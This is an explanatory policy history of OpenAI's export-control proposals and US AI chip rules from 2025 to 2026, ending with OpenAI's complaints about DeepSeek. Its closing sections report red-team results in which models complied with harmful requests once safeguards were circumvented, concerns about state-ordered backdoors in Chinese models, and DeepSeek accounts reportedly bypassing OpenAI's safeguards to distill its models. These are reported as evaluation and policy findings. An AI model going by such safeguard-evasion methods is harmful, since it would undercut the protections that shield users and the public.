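# OpenAI's positions on export controls since the January 2025 Economic Blueprint

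## US export controls on AI and OpenAI's January 2025 Economic Blueprint

On 13 January 2025, OpenAI published its Economic Blueprint, a 15-page policy paper containing its first recommendations on which countries should receive American artificial intelligence (AI). In March the company sent the White House a more detailed proposal that ranked countries in three tiers, and in May it launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme to build AI infrastructure with foreign governments. During the same months, the US government was rewriting its own AI export rules.

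### Export controls and AI chips

An export control is a legal limit on sending a technology to a given country or user. The government may require the seller to obtain a licence, or it may ban the transfer. In the United States, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president this power, which is exercised mainly through the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). According to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, requires licences for them and investigates violations. Its controls also cover re-exports, where a buyer in one country sends an item on to another.

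Since 2022 BIS has used these powers chiefly to restrict China's access to advanced AI chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of these chips, American firms dominate their export, and chips are harder to copy and easier to count than software. The first controls, in 2022, covered China and other countries under a US arms embargo. In 2023 BIS added licence requirements for parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. According to *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, officials worried that Chinese institutions could get round the ban by renting computing power from data centres abroad or by setting up shell companies in countries that were still free to import. In January 2026 BIS eased the controls on some chips for China, including Nvidia's H200, by moving them from presumed refusal to case-by-case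 review, the law firm Baker McKenzie reported.

### The AI diffusion rule

The Biden administration released its "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had handled exports to difficult countries one licence at a time. The model case was G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, which received Nvidia chips only after months of talks in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. Officials wanted to replace these negotiations with a standard procedure and to keep the largest computing clusters in the United States and a few allied countries.

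The AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. The first held eighteen allies, including Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, which kept almost unrestricted access to American chips. The third held countries under arms embargoes, such as China, Russia and Iran, which existing controls already shut out. The second tier held all other countries, including India and, as the Carnegie Endowment noted in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), Israel, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland.

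Most of the rule's numerical limits applied to second-tier countries. Each could import a total equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, then a standard chip for AI training, from 2025 through 2027. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could double that cap. A company could also buy up to about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence, and these did not count towards the national cap. The Carnegie Endowment thought this exemption too generous, since a buyer could multiply it by setting up shell companies. A company from a second-tier country, such as G42, could exceed its country's cap if it accepted security conditions and promised not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance.

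Large cloud companies from the United States or first-tier countries could apply for a single authorisation to build almost anywhere outside the third tier. In exchange, American firms had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States, and could place no more than a quarter outside the first tier and no more than 7 percent in any one second-tier country.

BIS also controlled model weights for the first time. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run it. The new control exempted models whose weights were already public, and no existing model reached its threshold.

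Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. Industry opponents argued that quotas and paperwork would drive second-tier countries to Chinese suppliers. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status." It told its officers not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement.

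A year after the announced repeal, however, GAO found that the rule was still legally in effect and that Commerce had not taken the steps needed to rescind it. Commerce had meanwhile drafted a regulation that would have required US approval for AI chip exports worldwide, but withdrew it in March 2026, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

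An interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investor newsletter (Gayed, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule in more detail. BIS restored the earlier licence requirements and added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the countries that need a licence. It cited the risk of diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes chips on to a prohibited one. Buyers headquartered in the US are exempt in those five countries. BIS also now requires a licence for chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies based in China. The Carnegie Endowment had warned in May 2025 that without a general framework smuggling would keep moving, perhaps to Latin America,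 and that each move would bring another round of controls. Brazil's addition to the list fits that forecast.

### Chris Lehane

Chris Lehane is the named author of OpenAI's position. He worked as a lawyer in Bill Clinton's White House and as press secretary to Al Gore, including during Gore's 2000 presidential campaign. He later ran policy and public affairs at Airbnb, which was then fighting city governments over short-term rentals.

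Lehane signed both the Blueprint and the March 2025 submission as OpenAI's vice president of global affairs. He had become chief global affairs officer by November 2026, when Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's policy chief sets five AI tests for 2028*, reported on his memo about the next presidential election. During 2026 he also led OpenAI's communications on an interim basis. Jill Hazelbaker, formerly of Uber, was due to take over that role in early December, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI hires Uber President Jill Hazelbaker to lead communications*.

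### What OpenAI asked for in the Blueprint

Export policy takes up little of OpenAI's Blueprint, titled *AI in America*, which also deals with child safety, state regulation, copyright and the power grid. Its main recommendation on exports is that the federal government should develop policies that let companies "securely share frontier models with US allies and partner nations", and should "limit the export of frontier models to adversary nations". OpenAI used "frontier models" to mean the large language models that lead on capability benchmarks. It justified the limit by saying that adversaries may be more likely to misuse the technology and may take the intellectual property.

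OpenAI did not say which nations it considered adversaries, although China is the only rival it discussed. It wrote "limit" rather than "ban", and it did not say what counts as exporting a model. A company can hand over the weights, or it can keep them on its own servers and sell access over the internet, as OpenAI did with its leading models, and the two call for different controls. In the same sentence as the recommendation on allies, OpenAI asked the government to preserve a "vibrant and innovative open-source community", but anyone in any country can download a model once its developer publishes the weights. OpenAI did not explain how to reconcile that with the limit on adversaries.

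A larger omission is that the Blueprint did not say whether the United States should restrict chip exports, to China or to anyone else. It listed chips first among the four "keys to winning on AI", ahead of data, energy and talent, and wanted the country to produce enough of them to make computing power abundant. The omission is conspicuous because the final text of the diffusion rule, which capped chip exports, came out the same day. On 13 January the newsletter Axios, in *Biden's last swing at AI chip rules* (2025), led with the rule and carried the Blueprint as its second item. OpenAI could hardly have responded to the final text in time, but drafts had leaked and other companies had been attacking the plan in public.

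What the company offered was a test of values. It wanted rules for AI to rest on what it called "democratic AI", which OpenAI (2025) defined by three features in its announcement of the Blueprint:

- a free market with fair competition;
- freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, within common-sense safety standards and with accountability for breaking them;
- prevention of government use of AI to amass power and control citizens, or to threaten or coerce other states.

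The definition covers how people build and use AI. It does not require the buying country to hold free elections, so a non-democratic government could in principle qualify by accepting conditions on use.

### The $175 billion argument

OpenAI argued that the United States should act quickly to attract the estimated $175 billion in global funds awaiting investment in AI projects. It said any money the United States failed to attract would flow to projects backed by China and strengthen the Chinese Communist Party's influence. It therefore called for the United States to build infrastructure fast at home and help its allies build on American technology.

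The $175 billion figure is older than the Blueprint, and its description changed over time. *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024), an OpenAI paper from September of that year, describes it as money in "global infrastructure funds waiting to be committed". According to a footnote, OpenAI added up infrastructure funds from industry sources, including the investment database Preqin, and selected those that invest in energy, renewable energy, telecommunications and utilities. AI was not one of the criteria. In comments to a federal agency that November, OpenAI (2024) still wrote of "global infrastructure funds". By January the description had changed to money awaiting investment "in AI projects", and Lehane told Axios that the company had identified "$175 billion in dry powder for AI infrastructure". Dry powder is money that investors have pledged to a fund and the fund has not yet spent.

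Some of this money could have gone into AI, since data centres need power stations and fibre-optic cable, and infrastructure funds finance both. But a fund that invests in utilities could also buy a water company, and OpenAI's method doesn't separate AI-related investments from others. The $175 billion is better read as an upper limit on what these funds might have put into AI than as money awaiting investment in it.

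The second premise is that the choice is between America and China. "There is no third option," OpenAI wrote in 2024, crediting the phrase to its chief executive, Sam Altman. Read literally, this was untrue when the Blueprint came out. Microsoft had just announced about $80 billion of spending on AI data centres for fiscal 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that over half would go to the United States. The rest was for projects that an American company would run in other countries. Foreign capital was also moving towards the United States. S&P Global (2025) noted later that month that the first equity funders of Stargate, OpenAI's plan to invest $500 billion in American AI infrastructure over four years, included SoftBank of Japan and the Emirati fund MGX. Stargate's planned investment alone was nearly three times the sum for which the two countries were supposedly competing.

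Elsewhere in the Blueprint, OpenAI put the point more carefully, urging the United States to channel the money into projects that support democratic AI "around the world". On this reading, the contest is between American and Chinese technology regardless of location, so a data centre in Norway would count as a success. One piece of evidence for such a contest is a count by the research organisation RAND, cited in OpenAI's September 2024 paper, of 155 AI-related projects in 64 countries that China's Digital Silk Road programme supported between 2000 and 2017.

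But those projects predate the boom in large AI data centres, and China had little to sell for such centres. The Carnegie Endowment reported that US officials saw no evidence in January 2025 that Chinese companies could export AI chips in quantity. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own advanced chips, and China was smuggling in foreign chips to meet its own needs. A fund manager who turned down an American AI project that year would more plausibly have invested outside AI, in a wind farm for example, than in a Chinese computing cluster. However, the Carnegie Endowment added that this American advantage could erode as China learned to make advanced chips at scale.

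The either-or also implies that caps on exports to India or Poland help China, since business that America turns away would go there. OpenAI did not draw this conclusion, but industry opponents of the diffusion rule were arguing the same thing. The premise supports sharing widely, but not the other half of OpenAI's recommendation, the limit on adversaries, which depends entirely on the brief remark about misuse and intellectual property.

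Some critics doubted OpenAI's motive as well as its reasoning. In TechTarget's *OpenAI faces backlash for its Economic Blueprint for U.S*, Kashyap Kompella, an analyst at RPA2AI Research, said that AI companies were playing to the incoming Trump administration and making the case for their own versions of the future, with China as "a convenient bogeyman". OpenAI did not immediately respond to TechTarget's request for comment. Self-interest does not make an argument wrong, and China's ambitions in AI are real, but OpenAI stood to gain directly from both the data centres and the export policy it recommended. That is a good reason to check its numbers, and the $175 billion figure holds up poorly.

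### The Compact for AI

OpenAI proposed a "Compact for AI" for US allies. Member countries would get easier access to capital and supply chains for AI infrastructure in return for agreeing to common security standards. The group would grow into a global network able to compete with China's infrastructure alliances.

Two months before the Blueprint, OpenAI (2024) published an infrastructure plan proposing a North American Compact for AI. The compact could later extend to the Gulf, with "the UAE and others in that region" hosting data centres under measures to safeguard the technology. Lehane said at the time that the compact could make American supply lines more resilient, according to Smart Cities Dive. In the Blueprint, OpenAI dropped the regional starting point and the mention of the Gulf, and opened the compact to "US allies and partner nations".

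The compact's terms resemble those of the diffusion rule's second tier, where countries and companies could also earn more access by accepting security conditions. BIS, however, had set numbers and named countries. OpenAI did not say who would write the compact's standards, who would check them, or what a member would lose by breaking them. The diffusion rule had caused most offence abroad over which countries counted as partners, and OpenAI did not answer that question until its March submission.

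## The three-tier proposal of March 2025 and "commercial diplomacy"

On 13 March 2025 OpenAI set out which countries it would treat as partners, in a 15-page submission to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was collecting proposals for a national AI Action Plan. In the export section, Lehane (2025) argued that export controls should both keep technology from China and help the United States in "winning diffusion", so that as much of the world as possible builds on American AI. He called the method "commercial diplomacy". The government would use access to American AI as an incentive for other countries to adopt it and accept security conditions. US officials had long used the phrase for promoting American exports in general.

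### Addressable markets

OpenAI took its measure of success from business plans. A company's total addressable market is usually all the demand for a type of product, and its serviceable addressable market is the part it can realistically supply. In the submission, the total market is the whole world except China and "its few allies", and the serviceable market is the countries that "prefer to build AI on democratic rails". OpenAI wanted the government to help as many of these countries as possible commit to American systems, and to have them promise to follow democratic principles that Washington would write. In its announcement of the submission, OpenAI (2025) called this a "commercial growth lens".

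The measure counts only adoption, so a sale to a careless buyer raises America's market share as much as a sale to a careful one. Preventing leaks therefore depends entirely on the security conditions. OpenAI gave no figure for either market. It also did not say how to count a country that buys from both America and China, as many governments would like to do.

### The three tiers

Lehane proposed keeping the diffusion rule's three-tier structure but moving many more countries into the top group.

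Tier I would include American allies, along with other countries that commit to what OpenAI called democratic AI and pose a relatively low risk of diversion. A country would show its commitment by deploying AI in ways that promote its citizens' freedoms. Tier I countries could buy American chips without a national cap. Data centres there might have to meet these conditions:

- no dealings with the military or intelligence services of Tier III countries, and no work for their missions or for human rights violators;
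- no Chinese-made equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend AI chips, and no Chinese models that create privacy or security risks;
- corporate control by companies headquartered in Tier I countries;
- up-to-date cybersecurity, protection of model weights and personnel checks, ideally to a standard shared by all Tier I governments.

Tier II would include only countries with a history of failing to stop controlled chips or other American intellectual property from reaching Tier III. Buyers there could still import advanced AI chips if they met the Tier I security requirements and adopted additional corporate governance controls and technical protections. The United States would help Tier II governments improve their security and set up a transparent process for judging when a country was ready for Tier I. To move up, a country would have to adopt democratic AI principles and manage the risk of diversion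 better.

Tier III, made up of China and a small group of other countries, would have no access to "democratic AI systems". Existing chip controls would stay. OpenAI suggested extending them to chips for large-scale inference (running a finished model to answer requests) and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding its successful attempts), as well as to components for making AI chips and data centres. Elsewhere in the submission, Lehane noted that OpenAI had made models more capable by giving them more computing power at inference. A chip too weak for conventional training could therefore still help a rival improve its models.

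The table compares the proposal with the diffusion rule. The chip figures come from the Biden White House's fact sheet, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the threshold for model weights comes from *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie.

| | Diffusion rule, January 2025 | OpenAI's proposal, March 2025 |
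|---|---|---|
| Top tier | 18 named allies | Allies, plus low-risk countries committed to "democratic AI" |
| Middle tier | All other countries | Only countries with a history of diversion |
| Bottom tier | Countries under a US arms embargo | China and countries aligned with its Communist Party, or countries under a US arms embargo |
| Caps on chips | About 50,000 per middle-tier country, or 100,000 with a government agreement | Abolished in Tier I and apparently in Tier II |
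| Way to gain access | Larger allowances for governments and companies that accept conditions | Promotion from Tier II to Tier I |
| Model weights | Licence needed for closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Controls, "if any", that balance protection against wider use |

OpenAI apparently wanted no country caps in Tier II, only stricter conditions on each buyer. It introduced its Tier II measures as coming "in addition to the steps above", and one of those steps was ending the caps. Ending them in Tier I alone would help only the countries that OpenAI wanted to promote to that tier, because the diffusion rule's first tier already had no caps.

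One of those conditions, the use of hardware-enabled mechanisms, depended on technology that was not ready. These mechanisms are chip features that help detect or prevent diversion, for example by reporting the chip's location. Lehane listed them among the protections a Tier II buyer might need, but he also asked for public-private partnerships to "rapidly mature, scale, and commercialize" them for future use. Until they were ready, the US government would have to hold back the chips or rely on company promises and inspections.

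OpenAI also wanted the government to coordinate global bans on AI infrastructure aligned with the Chinese Communist Party, including Huawei chips. This went further than the equipment condition for data centres, since it would shut Huawei out of whole national markets. Lehane listed it among the steps for expanding American market share, not among the security requirements. The ban is hard to reconcile with the first principle of democratic AI, a free market with fair competition. OpenAI could answer that competition with state-subsidised Chinese firms is unfair. It made that complaint about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek elsewhere in the submission, but did not use it to justify the chip ban.

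### Poland, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore

Poland belongs to NATO, yet the diffusion rule put it in the second tier and capped its chip imports. A Polish company that met the security requirements could still have bought up to about 320,000 more chips beyond the cap over two years. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirms that such purchases did not count towards the national total. Under OpenAI's scheme, Poland would enter Tier I as an ally and have no cap, but its data centres might have to give up Chinese equipment. BIS never enforced the diffusion rule, so Poland avoided the cap without having to accept OpenAI's conditions. Poland is also not among the countries that BIS added to its licence list in November 2026.

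The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is much harder to place in a tier. It is a US defence partner, but that may not make it an "ally" in OpenAI's sense. It is also a federation of hereditary monarchies, and one of OpenAI's principles rules out government use of AI to control citizens. The UAE would belong in Tier I if the US government accepted an Emirati promise not to use AI this way and judged the diversion risk low, but in Tier II if it found a history of diversion.

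BIS decided the UAE's actual status on other grounds. It moved the country into Country Group A:5, a favoured group made up mostly of NATO members and other allies, on 10 July 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for US security interests, including the strikes on Iran that began that February. BIS also cited Emirati commitments to protect American technology, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026).

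The new status still depends on who the buyer is. Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that BIS widened the exceptions to licensing but did not abolish it, and that BIS must approve recipients by name. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, Freifeld (2026) reported for Reuters that the approved buyers include the Emirati company G42 and several American companies, among them OpenAI. OpenAI benefits directly because it is developing a data centre project in the UAE, Stargate UAE. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the change, citing reported concerns about diversion to China and an Emirati royal's stake in a Trump family crypto company. The arrangement combines a Tier I label with something close to OpenAI's Tier II method, which judges buyers one at a time.

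Singapore's tier depends on what counts as a "history of failing to prevent" diversion. OpenAI did not say how many cases make a history, or whether a government fails when a private company deceives it. The Bureau of Industry and Security used a different test in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries because those countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". A country can present a high risk without a long record, for instance because a lot of trade passes through its ports. If Washington treated the risk as equivalent to a history, Singapore would fall into Tier II.

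Under OpenAI's proposal, Tier II buyers must meet the Tier I security requirements, and one suggested requirement is corporate control by a company headquartered in a Tier I country. A Singaporean company might then be unable to qualify for chips at all. Read strictly, this would leave Singapore's AI data centres to foreign owners. BIS similarly exempted buyers headquartered in the United States, provided they meet reporting requirements. OpenAI's version would be more open, since a Japanese or British owner would also qualify. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties, including import restrictions and a downgrade in export status, whereas OpenAI emphasised helping countries move to a higher tier.

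### Gaps in the scheme

Some countries fit none of the three tiers. An authoritarian state that is not a US ally and makes no promise about democratic AI fails the test for Tier I. If it has no record of diversion, it also falls outside Tier II, which is "limited to only" countries with a history of diversion, and if it is not aligned with China, it falls outside Tier III. The diffusion rule had no such gap because its second tier included every country not in the other two. OpenAI created the gap when it narrowed the middle tier to reduce the number of countries facing restrictions.

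Both obvious fixes have drawbacks for OpenAI. Admitting these countries to Tier I would fit its wish to sell widely but make the commitment to democratic AI optional. Putting them in Tier II would fit its language about values but revive the complaint that the diffusion rule treated countries as suspects when they had done nothing wrong.

Lehane defined Tier III in two ways that produce different lists of countries. He first described it as China and "a small cohort of countries aligned with the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. Two pages later, it included "any other country subject to a US arms embargo". The embargo list covers more than 20 nations, including Cuba, Libya and Sudan, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). The US imposes arms embargoes for many reasons, including civil wars and human rights abuses, so a country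 can be on the list without being aligned with the CCP.

Cambodia shows how the two definitions differ in practice. The State Department took it off the arms-embargo list in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Conforming Change to the Export Administration Regulations for Cambodia* (2026) brought the bureau's own rules into line in February 2026. Cambodia therefore left Tier III that winter under the embargo definition, but it could well have stayed under the alignment definition, since it remains one of China's closest partners in Southeast Asia. The embargo definition at least has the advantage that exporters can look up the list, while there is no official list of countries aligned with the Chinese Communist Party.

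### Model weights and open models

In January OpenAI wanted limits on exporting frontier models to adversaries. In March it wrote only that controls on model weights, "if any", should balance protecting American intellectual property against the wider use of American models. The new wording allows for the possibility of no controls on weights, although in the same submission OpenAI proposed barring Tier III countries from American AI systems.

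For closed models, the two positions can be reconciled. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can refuse customers in China without a law requiring it to, and OpenAI wanted security standards to prevent theft of the weights. This leaves decisions about access largely to the company, and the government has shown that it may not accept that. In June 2026 BIS imposed export controls on two models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, without needing a special rule on weights. ArentFox Schiff's *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026) reports that BIS relied on its powers over "emerging and foundational technologies" and on an existing rule against exports for military-intelligence use. Commerce lifted the controls by the end of the month.

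The tiers cannot keep open models from any country, because anyone can download the weights. Lehane called open versus closed AI "a false choice" and wanted open models to be readily available abroad. In August 2025 OpenAI acted on this by publishing the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Developers in Tier III countries could download them as easily as developers in Poland. This broke no export rule, since even the Biden administration's diffusion rule had exempted open weights.

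OpenAI had a reasonable case for publishing a model that developers could modify for free. An American model of this kind competes directly with DeepSeek's for developers in countries such as Brazil and Kenya, but Chinese developers get it too. The ban on Tier III access can apply only to closed models, so the submission's phrase "prohibited from accessing democratic AI systems" described a broader ban than OpenAI intended to carry out.

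### The AI Action Plan and the exports programme

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. In the plan's third pillar, on international policy, it called for exporting American hardware, models, software and standards to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, archived by AGORA). It warned that countries left without American AI would turn to America's rivals. OpenAI had presented the same choice in January.

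Several of OpenAI's narrower requests also have counterparts in the plan:

- **Standards bodies.** OpenAI wanted Washington to represent American companies there and encourage "pro-growth" rules. The administration promised to promote innovation and counter Chinese influence in them.
- **Chipmaking components.** OpenAI suggested controls on components used to make AI chips. The administration proposed new controls on the sub-systems of chipmaking machines.
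- **Chip security.** OpenAI wanted to develop hardware-enabled mechanisms. The administration proposed exploring one type, location verification, to check that chips are not in "countries of concern".
- **Diversion.** OpenAI offered risky countries help with security. The administration proposed closer monitoring of how buyers there use their chips.

Pillar III matches OpenAI's proposal less closely on Huawei, because it contains no coordinated ban on the company's chips. The administration wanted allies to keep adversaries from supplying their defence industries, but most of its pressure concerned what allies sell to China. If allies filled orders that American firms had to refuse, Washington could impose tariffs or extend its export controls to foreign goods made with American technology.

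The administration's plan omits the three tiers, the commitment to democratic AI, and the path from Tier II to Tier I. Pillar III also has no proposal to control chips specifically for inference or reinforcement learning. BIS came closer to that in its November 2026 rule on remote access, which targets rented computing power for "training or running" advanced models. The plan proposes no export controls on model weights, and its first pillar encourages open models.

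The American AI Exports Program comes closest to putting OpenAI's commercial diplomacy into practice. President Trump ordered it on the day the plan came out, and the Commerce Department launched it on 21 October 2025, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program*. Groups of companies offer "full-stack" packages of chips, data systems, models, security and applications. Each group must name its target countries and comply with export controls, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *AI Plan Seeks to Boost Exports, Strengthen Export Controls* explains.

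By July 2026 Commerce had received 78 applications, three times what it expected, and officials worried that they had too few staff to handle them, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (IANS, 2026). In November Commerce chose the first 33 groups. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now uses the term "super intelligence" instead of AI. American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). The selected groups also get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, open to applications from 30 November, covers individual deals that don't include the full stack.

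These benefits go to sellers, whereas OpenAI also asked something of the buying country in its plan. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the administration should use the programme as economic statecraft and not simply approve deals companies would pursue anyway. That criticism is more pressing in the single-deal phase, because a company can now bring Commerce a sale it has already arranged.

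National limits on chips, which OpenAI wanted to abolish, have returned through negotiation. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Of these, 200,000 are for data centres operated by American companies and 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company. The deal includes requirements on physical and remote access and on checking customers' identities. The ceiling is far higher than the diffusion rule's basic cap, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the rule counted in units of one older chip.

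None of the overlaps proves that OpenAI shaped the policy. Many companies asked for looser rules on exports to friendly countries, and Nvidia and Oracle had fought the country caps since January. The think tank CNAS (2025) saw signs of the turn towards promotion in the repeal of the diffusion rule and the Gulf deals, which both came about two months before the plan. Pillar III does not credit any company, but that proves little because the first page of OpenAI's submission allowed the government to reuse its contents "without attribution". The administration's omissions are better evidence of how much influence OpenAI had. It announced the end of the three-tier framework two months after OpenAI asked to keep it, and it did not adopt the addressable-market measure or the democratic AI test, the parts of the proposal most specific to OpenAI.

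## DeepSeek and OpenAI's record on keeping chips and models from China

OpenAI's case for shutting China out of American AI relied heavily on the example of DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, seven weeks before OpenAI sent its March submission to the White House. R1 performed close to the best American models, and anyone could download its weights. Lehane rated its reasoning "at best on par with several US models" but took its release as a sign that America's lead was narrowing.

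He also called DeepSeek "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available" and said Chinese law obliges it to hand over user data. He argued that building on its models in critical infrastructure was as risky as relying on Huawei, because the Chinese Communist Party could force the company to tamper with the models.

OpenAI offered almost no evidence for any of them. The only outside source it linked to was a Cisco blog post on a different subject, how often R1 complies with harmful requests. Cisco's researchers got R1 to comply with all 50 of their harmful prompts. In the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-4o complied with 86 percent and its newer o1-preview with 26 percent.

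### Subsidy and control

The subsidy claim has the least support. When OpenAI made it, DeepSeek's known funding came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund co-founded by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. Liang told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but the American embargo on advanced chips was. DeepSeek may well have had indirect help, since Chinese governments offer technology firms tax relief and cheap computing. By that standard, many companies are state-subsidised. In the same submission, Lehane supported tax credits, loans and government purchase guarantees for American AI infrastructure.

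There is more evidence of state influence, though it doesn't establish control. In *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party described ties to a state-linked hardware distributor and to Zhejiang Lab, a Chinese research institute. It also found that Liang controlled DeepSeek, which counts against state ownership. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence services, and that its name appeared more than 150 times in Chinese military procurement records. Willing support is a serious matter for export policy, but a company can work for its country's armed forces without being run by the state, and OpenAI itself sought national security work in its March submission.

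The distinction matters less in China than elsewhere because the party has many ways to pressure private companies. "State-influenced" would have been a defensible description in March 2025, but OpenAI chose a stronger one without supporting it.

### User data and sabotage

The claim about user data is the best supported. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, they must also cooperate when security agencies seek data to protect national security or investigate crimes. Under its privacy policy, DeepSeek stored user data on servers in China, where both laws apply.

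South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent user data abroad without consent, including the text of prompts, which went to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek told the regulator that it had done this to improve security and the user experience, and that it had stopped. China's foreign ministry has said in response to such concerns that Beijing never asks companies to collect or store data illegally. OpenAI's objection, however, was about demands that Chinese law allows, and it cited no case of the authorities making one.

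The risk also depends on how people use DeepSeek. Its app sends the company whatever users type, but a hospital that downloads the weights and runs them on its own servers sends DeepSeek nothing. OpenAI did not distinguish between these uses when it wrote that users gave up their privacy in exchange for a "freely available" product.

Downloading the weights does not remove the separate risk of sabotage. Lawyers have disagreed about the party's legal power to order sabotage since the dispute over Huawei. In 2018 Zhong Lun, a Beijing law firm, gave an opinion for Huawei that Chinese law did not authorise the state to order backdoors in the company's equipment. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, answered that the wording of statutes does little to restrain the Chinese state, since no court would stop it. Clarke's argument is stronger, so OpenAI was right that the party could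 probably compel a company like DeepSeek.

Lehane wrote only of the "potential" for manipulation in the submission, where he also asked the government to test foreign models for "back doors or malign influence". In November 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that R1 produced code with serious vulnerabilities about 19 percent of the time, but about 27 percent when the request described an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the higher rate was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow the party line than deliberate.

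In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. Such poor safeguards are a good reason to keep a model out of a power station, even if the Chinese Communist Party has no plan to misuse it. A month later Lehane (2025) asked the White House to make such comparisons of foreign models a regular part of CAISI's work and to publish advisories for operators of critical infrastructure. That would have given the argument against using these models in infrastructure a stronger basis than the March submission did.

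The comparison with Huawei is also weaker for downloaded models. A telephone network needs continuing updates from its supplier, which gives the supplier repeated chances to interfere. DeepSeek cannot alter a copy of R1 already on someone else's server, though customers take a new risk with each new version they download.

### The ban on Chinese models

OpenAI proposed keeping Chinese models that "violate user privacy and create security risks" out of partner data centres. It did not say whether this covered downloaded weights or only services that send data to China. A spokesperson told TechCrunch in March 2025 that OpenAI did not want to restrict people's use of models like DeepSeek's. It wanted to attach a condition to the supply of American chips. That condition could still restrict use, because a cloud company in Warsaw, for example, might have to stop offering R1 to its customers if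 it wanted Nvidia chips.

In June 2025 a bipartisan group of lawmakers introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies, according to AP's *Bipartisan bill aims to block Chinese AI from federal agencies*. By July 2026 the administration was weighing a wider ban. Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter defending open weights, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed it (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). None of the signatories sells access to a closed frontier model.

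The split closely follows commercial interest, although not signing a letter is different from supporting a ban. OpenAI earns its money from closed models, and free Chinese models undercut its prices. Stokel-Walker (2026) pointed out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that big American labs were warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese models were eroding their commercial edge. Chipmakers have the opposite incentive because every model needs chips, wherever it comes from.

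### Distillation

OpenAI's most specific complaint about DeepSeek came later and concerned distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In a statement included in the House Select Committee's 2025 report, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had bypassed its safeguards to extract its models' reasoning. In February 2026 OpenAI sent the committee a memo accusing DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on American labs. According to Bloomberg and Reuters, the company said accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party services to hide where their requests came from.

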